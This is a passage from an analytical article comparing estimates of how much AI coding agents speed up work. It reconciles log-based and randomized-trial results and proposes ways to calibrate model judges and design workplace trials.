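The no-AI trial at the start also has to use a task that people can do without AI in a reasonable time. If nobody could match Opus 4.6's eight-hour result that way, researchers couldn't calculate a useful uplift and would have to pick an easier result to compare. They would also need access to the older models, which AI companies can change or withdraw. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that companies keep fixed versions available to researchers throughout a study.

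## Do logs and trials agree when they ask the same question?

Published estimates range from a fivefold speedup to a 19% slowdown. The studies rarely addressed the same question, so the table below lists what each one measured. It also puts most results on one scale by giving them as a factor, meaning how many times as much people got done in the same time. For example, 24% more pull requests is a factor of 1.24, and tasks that take 19% longer are a factor of 0.84.

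| Study | Period and tools | What it estimates | Human time counted | Result (factor) | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chat logs | Autumn 2025, Claude chat | Saving on tasks people brought to the chat | Judge's guess at time spent in the chat | 80% less time (5) | Too high |
| METR, transcripts | January 2026, Claude Code | Saving on work that seven staff did with the agent | 10-minute windows with a typed message | 1.5 to 13 | Too high |
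| Epoch AI, pull requests | April 2025 to June 2026, Codex | By-hand hours in one day's merged code | None | By spring 2026, 8% of days held 24 hours of work or more | Too high |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, Microsoft | Early 2026, command-line agents | Effect of adopting on merged pull requests | All working time, indirectly | 24% more (1.24) | Too high if people adopted as work picked up |
| Chen and Stratton, 718 firms | 2021 to March 2026, agents | Effect of a firm's adoption on all its engineers | All working time, indirectly | 23% more pull requests (1.23), no clear rise in finished tickets | Too low for people who use agents |
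| METR, first trial | Early 2025, mostly Cursor | Effect of allowing AI on listed tasks | Whole task, with corrections after review | 19% more time (0.84) | Probably small for these developers |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025, newer agents | Effect of allowing AI on listed tasks | Whole task, as developers reported it | 18% less time (1.22) for returning developers, 4% less (1.04) for new ones | Too low |
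| Anthropic, social scientists | March to October 2026, Claude Code | Effect of two free months on research output | All working time, indirectly | 14% more projects started (1.14), no more papers | Too low for people who use agents |

### Which gaps are real

Two of these results conflict only if they cover the same quantity, kind of worker and generation of tools, and differ by more than their margins of error. No two rows meet all these conditions.

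METR's 0.84 and Microsoft's 1.24 don't necessarily conflict, because about a year of progress in coding agents separates them and the workers differed. METR's developers were maintaining code they had known for years, while the Microsoft engineers had chosen to adopt the new tools.

Anthropic's 5 and Chen and Stratton's 1.23 differ mostly because they measure different things. The 5 covers only tasks that people brought to the chat. If engineers gave agents 23% of their work, measured by the hours it would take by hand, and did that part five times faster, their whole job would go 1 / (0.77 + 0.23/5), or about 1.23, times faster. Both numbers could therefore be right for the same firm, as long as the number of pull requests grows in proportion to the work done, measured in those same by-hand hours.

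Matching results can also mislead. Microsoft's 24% is a gain per adopter, while the 23% across firms is an average over all engineers, whether or not they adopted agents. If agents had the same effect on each user in both settings, the average across firms should be smaller.

The gap that most needs explaining is between two METR studies. The median staff member in the transcript study had a factor of 3.9, while the second trial, which began only five months earlier, found at most 1.22, an 18% time saving. If the trial's developers used AI on 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, as in the first trial, that saving would be about 21% on the tasks done with AI. This is a factor of 1.3, a third of the factor from the transcripts.

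Errors by Amy Deng's model judge could account for most of the disagreement, and the tasks that developers held back from the trial could account for more of it. Deng also suspects that METR's first trial understated what AI can do, because developers worked on one task at a time. These corrections together may remove the disagreement. But the two studies followed different people, so comparing them can't settle whether the methods agree. Deng lists checking the transcript method against a trial as follow-up work.

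### Free accounts for 400 social scientists

Anthropic's trial with social scientists comes closest to a direct test, because one team surveyed both people who had chosen to use an agent and people who were randomly given one. The trial tests one weak point of usage logs, which is that the people in them chose to use the agent. It doesn't test the other, the use of a model judge, because its outcomes come from surveys.

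In March 2026, Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents, gave a random 400 of them access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over the next six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who were already using agents. In a recruitment notice for what appears to be the same study, MIT offered half of the participants two months of Claude Code on accounts donated by Anthropic and paid the others for taking part. That suggests the control group also had about 400 people.

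The voluntary adopters produced more research than non-adopters, and a language model graded their work higher on quality. Anthropic had already measured the output gap in its first survey, which covered the six months before the trial.

| Outcome over six months | Voluntary adopters compared with others, before the trial | Random access compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | About 10% more | 14% more |
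| Working papers posted | About 75% more | No more |
| Journal submissions | No more | No more |

Random access to agents did not produce an increase in working papers like the 75% in the middle column, though someone who saw only that column might conclude that agents nearly double the number of papers. Much of the 75% probably comes from differences between the people who adopted agents and those who didn't. The timing supports this, because Anthropic ran the first survey about two months after a burst of interest in Claude Code, and few researchers can take an empirical paper from idea to posting that quickly. Some adopters had surely started using agents earlier, but many of the papers they reported must have been under way before they had one.

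The trial can't show that selection explains the whole 75%, though. Adopters had more practice, and their work may suit agents best. The randomized group had two months of free access, and a project started in April may not become a paper until the following year.

The trial could also have missed a small effect on papers. Anthropic's first survey implies that non-adopters posted about two-thirds of a working paper each in six months. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 17% if paper counts varied only by chance. Real counts are probably more uneven, which would make the margin wider. The trial could easily have missed a true rise of 10%, although a rise of 75% would have been obvious.

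The random offer had a slightly larger effect on projects started than the gap between adopters and non-adopters, the opposite of the pattern for papers. The two figures cover different half-years, and their margins of error probably overlap. Still, selection doesn't always inflate such comparisons. In this study it seems to have inflated the result for papers but not for projects.

Starting a project is also an early outcome that takes little effort. Agents may have helped researchers try ideas they would otherwise have dropped, which could lead to better papers later or to more abandoned projects. Social scientists may have the same kind of bottleneck as software firms.

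### From an offer to actual use

The offer changed behavior only modestly. The table shows the share of each group that used AI for three research tasks.

| Task | Offered Claude Code | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 points |
| Robustness checks (repeating an analysis with different choices) | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

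About two-thirds of the people with a free account didn't report using AI to clean data, while a quarter of the control group used AI for this without a free account. Other researchers were adopting agents on their own at the same time. Among everyone surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. If everyone who regularly used agents in March still did in October, about a quarter of the others had started by then.

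The 14% is therefore the effect of access, an average that includes many people whose habits the offer didn't change. Dividing it by the difference in use gives an effect of use, as in the company trials of Copilot, but the result depends heavily on which difference you divide by.

| Difference in use caused by the offer | Implied rise in projects started among people who used AI because of it |
|---|---|
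| 7 points (analysis) | 200% |
| 11 points (robustness checks) | 127% |
| 30 points (invented) | 47% |
| 60 points (invented) | 23% |

The top two rows imply that people who began using AI for analysis because of two free months started three times as many projects as a result, which is hard to believe. The division is valid only if the offer affected projects solely by turning people who didn't use AI for a task into people who did. But many participants had probably asked a chatbot for code before, as most respondents to the first survey had. If the offer moved them from a chatbot to an agent, they count as AI users either way, and the formula attributes their extra projects to the few who started using AI because of the offer. The free subscription's end date might also have prompted people to start a project before it ran out.

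A better denominator would be the difference in regular use of coding agents during the two free months. Even then, the result would describe only people who use an agent when somebody gives them one. It would leave out the enthusiasts who had already paid for one, who make up most of the users in an AI company's logs.

### Correcting a factor of 5

Without a trial, an analyst can still correct a log-based factor for its known errors. The table below applies a factor of 5, the figure from Anthropic's chats, to a 40-hour week. Each row adds one correction to those above it. The low column combines all the pessimistic assumptions, and the high column all the optimistic ones. The decimals are there only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

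| Correction (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the factor from the log | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Sessions fill 25%, 40% or 50% of working time | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| The judge's no-AI times are 2.5, 1.5 or 1 times the true ones | 1.25 | 1.93 | 3.00 |
| Each hour in a session needs another 60, 30 or 6 minutes of checking and fixing | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.95 |
| People wouldn't have done 47%, 33% or 27% of the work by hand | 0.88 | 1.58 | 2.95 |

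In the middle column, the person spends 16 hours in sessions and 24 on everything else. At a factor of 5, the sessions produce work that would take 80 hours by hand, so the week holds 104 hours of work and the uplift is 2.6. If the judge's times are 50% too long, the 80 hours should be 53. Checking and fixing take 8 of the other 24 hours, leaving 16 for other work. A third of the 53 hours, about 18, is work the person would have skipped without AI. That work took about 5 hours in sessions, so it's worth between 5 and 18 hours, and the middle column uses the midpoint. The week is worth about 63 hours of work without AI, or 1.6 times a normal week.

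Some of these inputs have evidence behind them:

- **Share of work.** METR's staff typically spent about three hours with Claude Code on an active day, and one of them spent two, which is a quarter of an eight-hour day. The 50% comes from Anthropic, which puts average use among Claude Code users at 20 hours a week. That is half of a full-time week if all of it is human time.
- **Judge error.** The 2.5 matches the middle of the range of errors that Deng found. It's also the gap between the highest and lowest of Epoch AI's three judges on a typical pull request. The 1.5 is a guess.
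- **Rework.** All three numbers are guesses. The 6 minutes is close to the 9% of their time that developers in METR's first trial spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output.
- **Task substitution.** The 27% is from Anthropic's survey of its own staff and the 47% from eight pull requests at METR. What the extra work is worth is a guess. The low column counts it as worth only the session time it took, which assumes that people forgot about the checking when they chose to do it.

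The result runs from a 12% loss to almost a tripling, a range that includes Microsoft's 1.24, both results from METR's second trial, and Thomas Kwa's estimate for METR that coding agents more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers. A log-based factor of 5 therefore can't contradict any of them. The middle figure of 1.6 falls within the 1.4 to 2 that workers in METR's survey gave for the value of their work, but this is weak support because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their time.

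Stacking every pessimistic assumption exaggerates the uncertainty, since the four errors are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which matters most. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.1 when only judge error varies, from 1.3 to 1.7 when only task substitution varies, and from 1.4 to 1.7 when only the share of work or only rework varies. An analyst who can fix only one of these should fix judge error.

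### Calibrating the judge on a trial

A trial's no-AI group provides measured times for tasks done without AI, which usage logs lack. Researchers can use these times to correct the judge's estimates.

1. Give the judge the description and the finished change for each task in the no-AI group.
2. Compare its estimates with the recorded times and fit a curve that converts one into the other.
3. Apply the curve to the judge's estimates for the tasks done with AI.

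Judge A in the earlier example estimated 60, 120 and 240 minutes for tasks that really took 15, 60 and 240. The curve

true time = estimate² / 240

recovers all three real times. With real data the points would scatter around the curve, so it would correct the judge on average and not on each task.

Random assignment also allows a test of the judge that logs can't provide. Tasks were assigned to allow or forbid AI by chance, so both groups should have the same average T0. If the no-AI tasks took 100 minutes on average and the corrected judge estimates an average T0 of 130 minutes for the AI group, it is overestimating T0 for AI-written work. The likely cause is length, because developers added more lines when METR allowed AI. The analyst could then divide the AI group's estimates by 1.3.

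The correction applies only to the kind of work in the trial. In the pilot where outside researchers studied Claude usage data, Anthropic had them first test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. A judge calibrated on bug fixes in open-source projects could be similarly inaccurate on a company's private code.

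In the same pilot, METR compared Claude's time estimates with developers' known times, which is a first step toward calibrating the estimates. The correction needs the ratio of estimated to real time, but that wasn't yet public when Anthropic described the pilot in August 2026 because METR was still writing up the analysis. METR has published the data from both of its developer trials, so other researchers could attempt the same calibration if they can link the tasks to the finished code.

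### Delayed access with records for both groups

An employer buying an agent rarely needs to give it to everyone on the same day, so it could randomly assign half the staff to start in January and the other half in March. Everyone eventually gets access, so staff should be more willing to wait than METR's developers were to give up AI on half their tasks. The employer would collect session logs from the early group, and tickets, commits and working hours from both groups.

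Suppose that people in the early group work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them in agent sessions judged to make them 4 times as fast. From the log, they seem to produce 30 + 40 = 70 hours' worth of work, a gain of 30 hours. But they finish only 15% more work than the waiting group, a gain of 6 hours. Five hours of logged savings correspond to one hour of real gain. The employer can apply this ratio to later logs, once everyone has the agent and no comparison group is left.

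The rate would go out of date when a new model changed what people do with the agent or when the judge changed. The waiting group's delay also has to be short, because the measured gain shrinks if people in that group start using other AI tools. A good part of the control group in the social-science trial used AI anyway, and programmers would probably find their own tools even faster.

### Random tickets and small holdouts

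Employers could also randomize whether agents are allowed on each ticket. When a bug report enters the queue, the ticket software could decide by chance whether the developer who picks it up may use an agent. A company's queue already contains every ticket, including the kind that METR's developers withheld. Developers could still put off tickets where AI isn't allowed, but the analyst could detect this by counting the unfinished tickets in each group.

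Deng recommends that future trials let people work on several issues at once. A ticket trial could do this by randomizing batches. For example, a developer would receive five tickets together, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for the whole batch, and the trial would measure the time until the last ticket is finished. Researchers then wouldn't have to divide time between tickets when a developer works on one while an agent works on another.

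After a company has moved nearly all its work to agents, it can still keep a small random holdout, a few tickets each month that somebody does without AI. The size of the holdout limits the precision of the comparison, because the company has plenty of tickets done with agents. Suppose task times have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, which is a guess, and developers' forecasts remove about a third of the variance. A 95% margin of about 10% in either direction then takes roughly (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 250 held-out tickets. For a company that closes 10,000 tickets a month, that is 2.5% of one month's tickets. Some of them would be slow and unpopular. The company could pay a bonus for those or leave out the very largest, but then it wouldn't learn how agents affect the largest tickets.

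Each of these designs needs records that different organizations hold. An AI company has the session logs but can't see a customer's tickets, and it sells the product under study. Employers have both kinds of record for their own staff, but most have no reason to publish a result. Independent evaluators need volunteers. METR already has a pool of open-source developers, which it plans to keep observing after the second trial. If participants also shared their transcripts, METR could compute a log-based factor and a randomized estimate for the same people in the same months.
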